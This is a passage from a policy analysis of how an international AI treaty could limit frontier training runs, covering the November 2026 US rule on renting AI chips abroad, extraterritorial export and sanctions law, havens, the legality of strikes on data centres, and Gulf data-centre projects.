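The argument for the rule is that a rented H100 trains a model just as well as one the developer owns, so a ban on selling chips to China achieves much less if Chinese companies can use them remotely. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

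The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports every part of it, since Congress hasn't passed the bill that would clearly cover remote access. The requirement that existing data centres get a licence is probably the weakest part. A data centre that keeps serving a Chinese customer with chips it already has isn't obviously exporting anything, and WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS also doesn't define the "significant" computing power for which a data centre needs this licence, though it apparently means more than 12 million TPP.

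Enforcement would be difficult even if the law were clear. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, a data centre at the limit of 758 H100s would draw about three-quarters of a megawatt, making it far too small for satellites to find reliably. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely only at data centres above 10 megawatts. Below that size, officials have to depend on sellers' paperwork, and a dishonest operator could lie about who logs in to its servers as easily as a broker can lie about where servers are going. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would help officials count the chips, but as the country's trade minister has described it, operators wouldn't have to name their tenants.

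The Commerce Department may not enforce the rule eagerly either. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive drove the decision, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Because BIS decides licences case by case, the same rule could stop most rentals or allow most of them, depending on who is in charge and how much they want good relations with Beijing at the time.

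The list of countries is also open to question. The limit on rentals applies worldwide, but officials can review every deal before the chips ship only if BIS requires a licence for the destination itself. BIS already required one for China and a number of other countries, and the rule adds six more. A broker can avoid that review by using a country that isn't covered. India isn't among the six, for example, although C4ADS found shipping records of Nvidia chips that reached China through it. National Law Review notes that the rule provides a way to add countries, but BIS will usually be reacting to diversion that has already happened.

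Much of the burden falls on host countries. Malaysia has 27 new data centres, and their operators must now turn away large Chinese customers or wait for a licence. An American cloud company can import chips to Johor without a licence if its suppliers file monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one, but the limit on Chinese rentals applies to both. The Malaysian government says it welcomes investment in data centres but won't let anyone use the country to get around export controls. China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests, Global News reports.

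It is too early to know how well the rule works. The deadline for existing data centres hasn't passed, and nobody has published figures on how many have applied for a licence or dropped Chinese customers.

### What a tenant could train under the limit

The 12 million TPP limit describes how fast the rented chips can work, while a treaty's training threshold counts how many operations a run uses. The time the customer spends on the chips connects the two. Take 750 H100s, which come to just under 12 million TPP, and assume as before that each performs 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP a second:

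750 x 4 x 10^14 = 3 x 10^17 FLOP a second

10^24 / (3 x 10^17) ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 39 days

A Chinese developer could therefore exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than six weeks, using chips that a data centre may rent to it without triggering the new provision. The table compares this with the allowances in the AI Diffusion Rule and with the largest cluster that would not have to be declared under MIRI's draft.

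| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, undeclared cluster | 16 | 5 years | 6 x 10^22 |
| November 2026 rule, rentals to listed countries | about 750 | 39 days | 2.6 x 10^24 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, one customer's yearly purchases without a licence | about 1,700 | 17 days | 6 x 10^24 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, default allowance for one country | about 50,000 | 14 hours | 1.7 x 10^26 |

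The older control makes this slightly harder, if BIS interprets it correctly. A Chinese customer that uses more than half of a data centre of any size can trigger a licence requirement. To rent 750 H100s without a licence, the developer would need a data centre with at least 1,500. That isn't much of an obstacle, since such a data centre would draw only about 1.5 megawatts.

At the same speed, a larger run of 10^25 FLOP would take almost 13 months, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. To perform 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, a developer would need 29,000 H100s, or the permitted 750 from each of about 40 data centres. If the developer joined the data centres into one system, BIS could argue that they were linked and count their chips together. But each operator would see only its own 750 chips and might not know that the developer was renting from the others.

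The limit therefore makes some sense for the American government, which wants to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models. But it is much too high for a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To keep a single customer from reaching that total within a year, an operator would have to limit it to about 80 H100s, or 1.3 million TPP. Even that would fail if the customer rented 80 chips from each of several operators.

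### How a treaty could control rentals

A treaty would do better to limit each customer's total use. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, whether the customer uses 750 chips for 39 days or 80 chips for a year. Cloud companies often charge by the hour, so they have to track how much each customer uses. If they reported this use to a common register under the customer's real owner, inspectors could add up rentals from many data centres. Inspectors would still need to separate training from ordinary use, because a company running a popular chatbot could use 700,000 chip-hours without training anything.

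Rented chips are easier for inspectors to deal with than smuggled ones because their location is known and the operator can cut off a customer in minutes. If the US rule works, it could end Chinese use of hundreds of thousands of chips without anyone having to find or seize them, which no anti-smuggling measure could do for chips already in China.

The timing would have to be much stricter, however. An existing customer with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 x 10^25 FLOP, 30 times MIRI's limit, during the 90 days that BIS gives data centres to get a licence. If the customer had already downloaded the weights, it would keep the trained model even after losing access to the chips. Treaty members could give operators months to complete paperwork, but would have to stop large training runs on the first day.

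They would also have to word the ban carefully. Rentals grew for three years while BIS and the industry disagreed about what the phrase "for an entity" meant in a regulation. MIRI's draft is better in this respect because it bans the training itself, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them.

American leverage over foreign data centres is the part of the US approach that would be hardest to copy. Their operators have a reason to obey Washington because they want to buy the next generation of chips, and BIS can block the sale. Under MIRI's draft, parties would normally stop selling chips to non-parties from the start. An operator in a haven with 30,000 H100s would then have no future supply to lose, and could rent them to anyone who paid. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country that failed its assessment could regain access to chips by improving its rules, so its data centres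 would still have a reason to turn some customers away.

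## How far a country's law can follow its companies, people and products abroad

The American rule on rented chips applies to data centres in Malaysia, although Malaysia never agreed to it. By contrast, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent, under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. *Article 34*, a scholarly commentary, bases this principle on the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that it isn't absolute.

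The exceptions would help treaty members only a little. Under Article 35, an outsider can take on an obligation by expressly accepting it in writing, so a government that refused to join could still agree to one duty, such as letting inspectors into a particular data centre. Rights are easier to give, because Article 36 presumes that the outsider agrees unless something indicates otherwise. Article 38 does not prevent a treaty's rule from becoming customary international law, which binds states that never signed. But most states must first follow the rule and regard it as law, which usually takes years, and a state that objects consistently from the start can normally stay exempt.

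A haven outside the treaty would not breach it by hosting a forbidden training run. Members would have to rely on their own laws governing companies, people and goods, which can apply far beyond their borders.

### Making law and enforcing it

A state has much more freedom to make laws about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the 1927 Lotus case, after Turkey prosecuted an officer of a French ship over a collision at sea. The court held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, but left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. Most lawyers now think a state needs a recognised reason to apply its laws abroad, such as the offender's nationality, effects felt at home or a threat to its security.

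Suppose an American engineer helps with a forbidden training run in a haven. Congress can make that a crime, but American agents can't arrest her or search her office there unless the haven agrees. They can freeze her bank account in the United States, wait for her to come home or ask another country to arrest her when she travels. The law's practical force against her or her employer depends on what they own or want in countries that will cooperate.

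### Companies

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is a useful test of whether governments will police their own companies abroad. Its parties promise to make bribing foreign officials a crime. If a French company bribes a minister in a country outside the convention, France can still prosecute the company. The 47 countries in the convention's working group account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90% of outward foreign investment, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). An AI treaty could cover most frontier developers with far fewer members.

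Many of these governments have done little with the law. By the end of 2024, the convention's 46 parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 315 companies and 752 people for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings, or about 12 companies a year among all the parties. Sixteen parties had never reported a conviction or sanction. Belgium convicted five people between 2013 and its latest review and sanctioned no companies, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*. It is hard to believe that companies from sixteen countries paid no bribes in 25 years, though these figures don't measure how much bribery takes place.

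A government that enforces the law can later decide to enforce it less. Compliance Chief 360's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement post-FCPA Pause* describes a retreat by the US Justice Department from foreign bribery cases, while British, French and Swiss authorities formed a joint taskforce in March 2025. A government that prosecutes bribery may cause its own exporters to lose business, and most of the benefit goes to people abroad. Governments would have a stronger motive to stop dangerous AI training, because it would endanger their own citizens. But a government that hoped to benefit from a haven's research might still choose not to enforce the law.

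The convention's review process would be worth copying. The working group evaluates every member and publishes all its reports. No country can veto the findings, whereas the United States and China apparently could under MIRI's draft.

A developer's foreign subsidiary raises a further problem because it is a separate company under the host country's law. Governments can address this by holding the parent responsible. American sanctions on Iran, for example, cover foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control, and the government can penalize the parent for a subsidiary's violations.

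Until recently, a subsidiary of a company on America's Entity List of restricted companies could avoid the restrictions if it was a separate company that the list didn't name. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed companies own at least 50%. The rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so stakes of 30% and 20% are enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Because the test is ownership rather than control, a listed company could hold 49% of another company's shares and the right to appoint its board without automatically bringing it under the rule.

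The rule was in force only briefly before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. If treaty members relied on national regulations against havens, a member's government could likewise trade away its own regulation in negotiations about something else.

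### People

In October 2022 the United States restricted what Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers, as well as what companies could sell them. Citizens and permanent residents needed a licence to help certain factories in China develop or make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved. An American engineer couldn't avoid the rule by leaving an American employer for a Chinese one. Within days ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment company, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

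Such a rule can work quickly because most people want to be able to go home. It is also fairly cheap to enforce against the few hundred people who matter most in frontier AI. But an employer can replace Americans with people of other nationalities, so a treaty would need similar laws in every member state. Researchers could also give up their citizenship, though few would probably do that for a job.

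### Products

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The United States used it in 2020 against Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that also designs chips. BIS had put Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List in May 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell them American goods, or foreign goods with more than a certain share of controlled American content. But Huawei could still design a chip and pay a foreign foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) to produce it.

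BIS's rule of May 2020 brought those chips under American control. It applied when a listed Huawei company had produced the design, the foundry's essential equipment was made using specified American technology or software, and the seller knew that Huawei would receive the chip. Equipment for testing chips counted as essential. The finished chip didn't have to contain any American parts. Foundries had until mid-September to deliver chips already in production.

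TSMC, the foundry in Taiwan that made Huawei's best chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei took about three years to start selling a phone with a comparably advanced new chip, made by a Chinese foundry. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the chip. The rule seriously damaged Huawei, but it also encouraged China to build its own chip factories, and a foundry could still break it unknowingly if a customer hid the real buyer.

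The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used the rule more widely. It applied the rule to two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. BIS added further versions in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

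The November 2026 rule on rented chips also requires foundries and packaging companies anywhere in the world to get a licence before they transfer certain AI chips, unless BIS recognises the chips' designer as approved or authorised. Holland & Knight note that a new designer based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, because only companies from certain countries and Taiwan can. A chip design company started by a haven would have the same problem. The rule covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled chips, however small the American share of their value.

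This is the most useful precedent for a treaty because it works through a few factories and doesn't depend on where the developer is. But it would need some diplomacy, because China objects to such rules and, as a founding member, would have to accept the American rule or write its own for Chinese technology.

### Customers

A country can also set conditions for anyone who wants to do business with its residents. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies the law to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A treaty member could go further and ban any model whose developer couldn't prove that it stayed under the training limit. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove what happened inside a haven, because a model without that proof would be illegal to sell.

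The prosecution of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows how this can work against an offshore company. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, is Canadian, and its main exchange operated outside the United States. Because Binance served American customers, it had to register with the US Treasury and take measures against money laundering. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate American exchange. According to the US Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, executives secretly planned to keep the most valuable customers by helping them open new accounts under offshore companies, and employees encouraged customers to provide information suggesting that they were outside the United States.

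The company pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit it had made from American users. It also accepted an independent monitor for three years. Zhao, who lived in the United Arab Emirates, flew to Seattle to plead guilty, although the Emirates had no extradition treaty with the United States. The company evidently valued its access to American customers and banks enough to accept these terms.

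But the case is less encouraging as a model for an AI treaty. Americans traded on Binance for more than five years before the authorities settled with it, while a forbidden training run might take a hundred days, and a fine afterwards wouldn't undo the training. These laws also depend on a government that wants to enforce them, and in October 2025 President Trump pardoned Zhao.

### A developer that leaves in stages

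Suppose the United States, China and the EU have joined a treaty that bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and each has passed laws like the ones above. An American developer opens a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and gives it 29,000 H100s, enough to complete such a run in a hundred days. At this stage, members can use all of these laws against the developer. The United States can order the parent company in California to stop the run, and can prosecute its executives if they refuse.

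The developer then sells the subsidiary to a holding company in the haven. The subsidiary no longer has an American parent, but Americans may still own it through the holding company. If the founders do, a law on citizens can reach them personally. Investors may be covered too. Since January 2025 the United States has banned Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that train AI systems above 10^25 FLOP, and Congress could pass a similar rule for havens. The sale therefore avoids such laws only if people from outside the treaty countries really buy the company.

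Next the company replaces its American staff. Engineers from China or Germany would pose the same problem, since those countries have their own laws under the treaty. The company has to hire from countries outside the treaty, which leaves it a much smaller pool of experienced people.

Replacing the American chips is harder. American law still applies to the H100s after the sale, although officials can't seize them without the haven's help. If the developer orders its own design from TSMC, the foreign direct product rule bars TSMC from delivering the chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world could also violate US export controls, because their makers had probably used American technology. China would in any case have promised under the treaty not to sell them. The developer could avoid the product rules only by using a factory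 without any American technology, and no haven could build one for frontier chips soon.

Finally, the developer gives up its customers in member states. The table summarises which laws still apply after each change.

| What the developer has replaced so far | Law on companies | Law on citizens | Law on products | Law on market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applies through the parent | Applies | Applies | Applies |
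| Its American parent | No longer applies if the new owners are outside the treaty | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Its American staff as well | No longer applies | No longer applies if the new staff and owners come from non-parties | Applies | Applies |
| Its US-origin chips as well | No longer applies | No longer applies | Applies unless the new chips involve no American technology | Applies |
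| Its customers in member states as well | No longer applies | No longer applies | Applies unless the new chips involve no American technology | No longer applies |

Some of these changes are much harder than others. A developer can use lawyers to replace its parent company in months, but it can't easily find a substitute for TSMC. Losing the customers would ruin a commercial developer but might matter little to one funded by a government. The law on products would therefore be the most useful to members, provided the developer didn't already have the chips it needed. If it did, that law would give members grounds to punish it but no direct way to switch the chips off.

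Even after all these changes, members could claim the right to prosecute the developer's staff, though they would still have to arrest them. States have traditionally punished foreigners for a few acts committed abroad that threaten the state's security, such as counterfeiting its currency, and members could argue that building superintelligence is another such act.

### How a haven could resist

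A haven could pass a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey another country's rules. The EU has had one since 1996 and extended it in 2018 to renewed American sanctions on Iran. European companies such as Total and Maersk pulled out of Iran anyway, because they had far more to lose in the United States. A small haven's statute would probably do even less to keep a foreign cloud company or chip supplier in the country.

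A large country can retaliate more effectively than a small one. In April 2025 China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American companies and put 11 on a list of "untrustworthy" entities, according to Libnanews' *China–United States*. It later suspended these measures as part of the truce with Washington. If China stayed outside the treaty, it could shield its companies by threatening to cut off supplies that members need, a threat few other potential havens could match.

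Havens could also refuse to provide evidence. A prosecutor who wants to prove that a company trained a model above the limit needs records from its data centre or testimony from its staff. The United States partly addressed the problem of uncooperative governments in its 2022 rules. If a government stops American officials from checking how a company uses controlled goods, the United States may restrict exports to that company without proving a violation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*. This method is much weaker against a haven that already gets nothing from members.

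Extradition would rarely work either. Most extradition treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries, and a haven wouldn't have made large training runs a crime. It could therefore refuse to hand over a developer even if it had an extradition treaty with the United States.

Members could still make it risky for the developer's staff to travel. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in Vancouver at the request of the United States. She fought extradition for almost three years. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them when she went home under a deal with American prosecutors. An engineer at a company in a small haven couldn't expect that kind of support, and might hesitate to attend a conference abroad.

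None of this does much about model weights that a developer in a haven publishes for free. A market regulator has no sale to stop, and people in member states can download the files from anywhere. Members could punish websites that host the weights and companies that use them, but they couldn't recover copies people had already downloaded.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, addressed weights more directly. It extended the foreign direct product rule to certain unpublished weights, so that the United States could control models trained abroad on chips made with its technology. Reviving that extension might deter a company from selling its weights privately, but would have little effect on weights that were already public.

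However, free release makes it harder to pay for training. A company that had spent $900 million on chips and expected to earn it back from customers in member states couldn't do so by giving the model away. The developers most likely to publish anyway are those with a government sponsor or another business that benefits from the release.

### Whether members could lawfully attack a data centre

If these laws failed, members could turn to the protective actions in MIRI's draft, which range from sabotage to military strikes. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state (Article 2(4)), except in self-defence (Article 51) or when the Security Council authorises it.

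Trade sanctions, which the draft would normally have members try first, are the easiest to justify. A state is generally free to stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervening in other states' affairs, although it did violate a treaty between the two countries. Members of the World Trade Organization would have to rely on its exception for essential security interests. Many developing countries, however, regard unilateral sanctions as illegal coercion.

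Sanctions are harder to defend when they break an obligation the sanctioning state already has. International law lets a state take such countermeasures when another state has acted unlawfully, but a haven that never joined the treaty does not act unlawfully by hosting the training. Treaty members could stop selling it chips, but they might struggle to justify freezing its central bank's reserves.

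How the law treats sabotage depends on the damage. A cyber operation that physically destroys equipment is probably a use of force. If it only corrupts data or slows a training run, some lawyers think it violates the target's sovereignty, while others, and the British government, deny that sovereignty alone forbids it. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a program reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet is weak evidence of what the law allows, because states help to shape customary law when they act openly and claim a right to do so, and neither government has officially taken responsibility.

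The draft justifies military force as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member and that the threat could develop so fast that members would have to act before it existed. Lawyers can strengthen this argument by pointing out that self-defence would be useless if a state had to wait until it could no longer save itself. Once a developer finishes training, it can copy the weights to other countries within hours, so the last good opportunity to stop a dangerous system might come during the training run, even if any harm was months away.

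The main obstacle is the text of Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the haven may not intend to hurt anyone. Many governments accept that a state may act shortly before an attack. The classic standard, set by an American secretary of state in the 1840s, requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That would be hard to meet when a training run lasts a hundred days, because other states would have time to deliberate.

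Members would also need convincing evidence that this particular run could produce superintelligence. The draft presumes that any run above its limits aims at superintelligence, but that presumption binds only its members, so the case would depend on what scientists knew about the danger at the time.

The historical precedents support the draft less than Scher and colleagues suggest. They cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. States do attack weapons programmes, but governments and lawyers disputed the legality of both campaigns. Iran was also a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm, but a haven would have no such obligations concerning AI. The closest precedent may be Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which Israel defended as stopping a future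 nuclear threat. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

Members can't solve the problem by promising each other not to treat protective actions as aggression. A member that signs the draft has arguably consented in advance to some actions on its own territory, but a non-party hasn't, and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. On the usual reading, bombing a haven's data centre would therefore be illegal unless the Security Council authorised it. The argument about the last opportunity is serious, and some governments would probably accept it if they believed humanity's survival was at stake, but no court has endorsed anything like it.

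Governments might attack regardless of the law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will deter each other's most ambitious AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, covertly at first and through wider hostilities in dire circumstances. That prediction doesn't establish that such attacks would be legal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is less certain that leaders would carry out the threat, since most past sabotage took place in wartime and destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. A strike on a small haven would carry less risk of a major war, unless a nuclear power had promised to protect the haven.

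The draft is meant to deter havens with the possibility of force, so that members never have to use it. But if the force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of such a threat. A government that joined under threat of an airstrike could later argue that it had never been bound, keep its chips and order the inspectors out.

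## What it would take to move a frontier developer to another country

A developer that left a treaty country would have to move a working business, and other companies own much of what that business needs to operate. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their training chips from American cloud companies, which might not want to leave.

How much has to move depends on the planned training run. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any published draft treaty, takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents and 290 megawatts (MW) of power for a hundred days.

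### What moves quickly and what doesn't

Transferring the files would be the easiest part of the move. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second can deliver a terabyte of model weights in under 15 minutes. If the training data came to 200 terabytes, it would take about two days.

The essential people could follow within weeks. If David Luan is right that fewer than 150 researchers can handle a very large computing budget, they would all fit on one airliner. A frontier developer also employs many people to sell and maintain its products, but could finish a training run without most of them.

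Even the chips are fairly easy to carry. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 290,000 chips would fill about 36,000 servers weighing 4,700 tonnes in total, which a large cargo plane could carry in around fifty flights. It would be harder to get both the servers' owner and the home government to let them go, and to secure a building at the destination with enough power and cooling.

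Two projects in the Gulf suggest how long such a data centre takes to build. Construction of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, began in 2025, and the first 200 MW were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that construction began at Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, in September 2026, and that the first foreign tenant expects to move in from the last quarter of 2027. Both projects have willing governments and suppliers, but both need more than a year to provide less than 290 MW.

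The developer would need at least $9 billion for chips at 2025 prices. A rich government could provide that quickly, but private investors would ask who would buy the developer's models. If treaty members banned them, the developer might need years to find enough customers elsewhere.

Replacement chips matter less at first. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips or memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, 290,000 chips would have 6,000 to 7,000 such faults in a hundred days, and a restart would fix some of them. A developer with 2% or 3% more chips than it needed could therefore finish one run without buying any more. Keeping up over several years would be much harder if members continued to build better chips.

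| What the developer needs | Amount for a 10^27 FLOP run | Time to move or replace it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Up to about 200 terabytes | Minutes to days | Security at the old data centre |
| Essential researchers | Perhaps 150 people | Weeks | Families, visas and laws on members' citizens |
| Money | At least $9 billion | Weeks from a government, months from investors | Frozen accounts and doubtful revenue |
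| Chips it already uses | 290,000 H100s | Weeks by air | Export controls and the owner's consent |
| New chips | The same computing power | A year or more | Export licences and limited production |
| Building and power supply | 290 MW | One to two years | Foreign equipment and local permits |
| Customers | Enough to pay for the next run | Years | Bans in member states |

The times are rough estimates that assume nobody tries to stop the developer. Based on them, a developer in a hurry would probably look for a country that already had a large data centre with the chips installed.

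### What the Gulf states have built

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the best places to look for such a data centre outside the United States and China. They have money, cheap energy and governments that can approve a large project quickly. Both are building with the US government's approval, and neither is trying to become an AI haven.

Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus led by G42, an AI company that the Emirati national security adviser controls. Stargate UAE should eventually have 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of capacity and cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first 200 MW were due to start operating in 2026. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the project. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter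 of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Saudi Arabia's projects are at an earlier stage. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, has launched a cloud service that runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, and says a system with AMD chips is also live, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Adobe is due to become the first global software company to move AI work onto Humain's hardware, but it will use Qualcomm's chips to caption data, a far less demanding task than training a frontier model.

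In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia as the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia deal to as much as 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. EnterpriseAM reports that about 6,000 were due by the end of the year and the rest from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of this is for an American customer that Humain has not named.

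Planned capacity is far larger than what has been ordered. Humain wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, and the Saudi technology minister visited Silicon Valley in September 2026 to court AI companies with a national plan for over 14 gigawatts, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

The table estimates how long training would take at each project by assuming that each megawatt runs 1,000 H100-equivalents. Humain's first order fits this assumption well. Its 6,000 B300s draw 14 MW and equal 15,000 H100s, if each B300 matches about two and a half H100s. Later chips should do more computing per megawatt, so the larger sites could train faster than the table shows.

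| Project | Status in late 2026 | Power | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, first chips of the October deal | Due by the end of the year | 14 MW | 14,000 | 5.7 years |
| Humain, whole October deal | Remainder due from mid-2027 | 84 MW | 84,000 | 11 months |
| Stargate UAE, first part | Almost finished in October | 200 MW | 200,000 | 145 days |
| Oxagon, first phase | 100 MW of it under construction | 360 MW | 360,000 | 80 days |
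| Stargate UAE, complete | Under construction | 1,000 MW | 1,000,000 | 29 days |
| Whole UAE campus | Planned, with the layout under review | 5,000 MW | 5,000,000 | 6 days |

Within a year or two, the Gulf will probably have enough hardware for the largest training run that any draft treaty would allow. These times are for one developer using the whole site, but the owners intend to share it among many customers, most of whom will run finished models.

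The hardware also comes with conditions. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips. The UAE is also subject to the American licence requirement of November 2026. Humain can choose between Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, but all three are American, so Washington can stop any of them from supplying it.

War has made the region less attractive. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services there were still disrupted six months later. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a published video. Four people told Reuters that the campus will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, some perhaps underground. Two people said officials were considering putting the facilities with the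 most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

A government that fears Iranian drones has a legitimate reason to build several smaller, protected sites. This would complicate a treaty, because such sites would be harder to inspect, and harder to destroy if the government later decided to host a forbidden training run.

### Data embassies

A developer that moves its model to a foreign country has to trust the host not to seize the computers or read the files. To address this, Saudi Arabia has proposed treating some foreign computer systems like embassies. In April 2025 it published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which a foreign operator would answer only to its home country's laws and the Saudi state would promise not to intrude, according to Computer Weekly.

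The draft describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data in Saudi Arabia under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would operate a data centre under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would store customers' data under a foreign state's law.

The law is apparently still a draft. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, says that the kingdom has not enacted it. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published by the consulting firm DGA Group in July 2026, does not list it among the new Saudi AI policies. CMS adds that the draft, despite its name, covers data storage and does not regulate AI systems.

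The idea has precedents. Estonia keeps backup copies of government data in Luxembourg under a similar arrangement, Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy. But keeping a copy of a land register abroad is much less sensitive than training the world's most powerful AI system there. Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals in Dubai for Knight Frank, liked the Saudi proposal but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" A host that made the promise by decree could presumably withdraw it the same way.

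A data embassy could extend a treaty's reach instead of offering a haven from it. If the United States had joined a treaty and an American developer trained in a data embassy in Saudi Arabia, the American ban would apply there too. The embassy agreement could also give the United States advance permission to enforce the ban there. Treaty members might copy the idea by asking countries that won't join to let a developer's home state send inspectors to the developer's data centres.

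The danger comes from developers whose home country hasn't joined the treaty. Saudi Arabia could sign it and still have a data centre on its territory where it had promised not to enforce the treaty. Even so, MIRI's draft would require Saudi Arabia to stop a training run there, so any member with a data embassy law would need an exception for inspectors.

### Manus leaves China

The closest thing to a real test is the AI company Manus, which moved from China to Singapore. Manus makes an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, a few months after launching the agent, Manus reinvented itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It kept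 only its core technical staff and closed its services in China, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The move took months rather than years because Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it had no large training cluster to replace.

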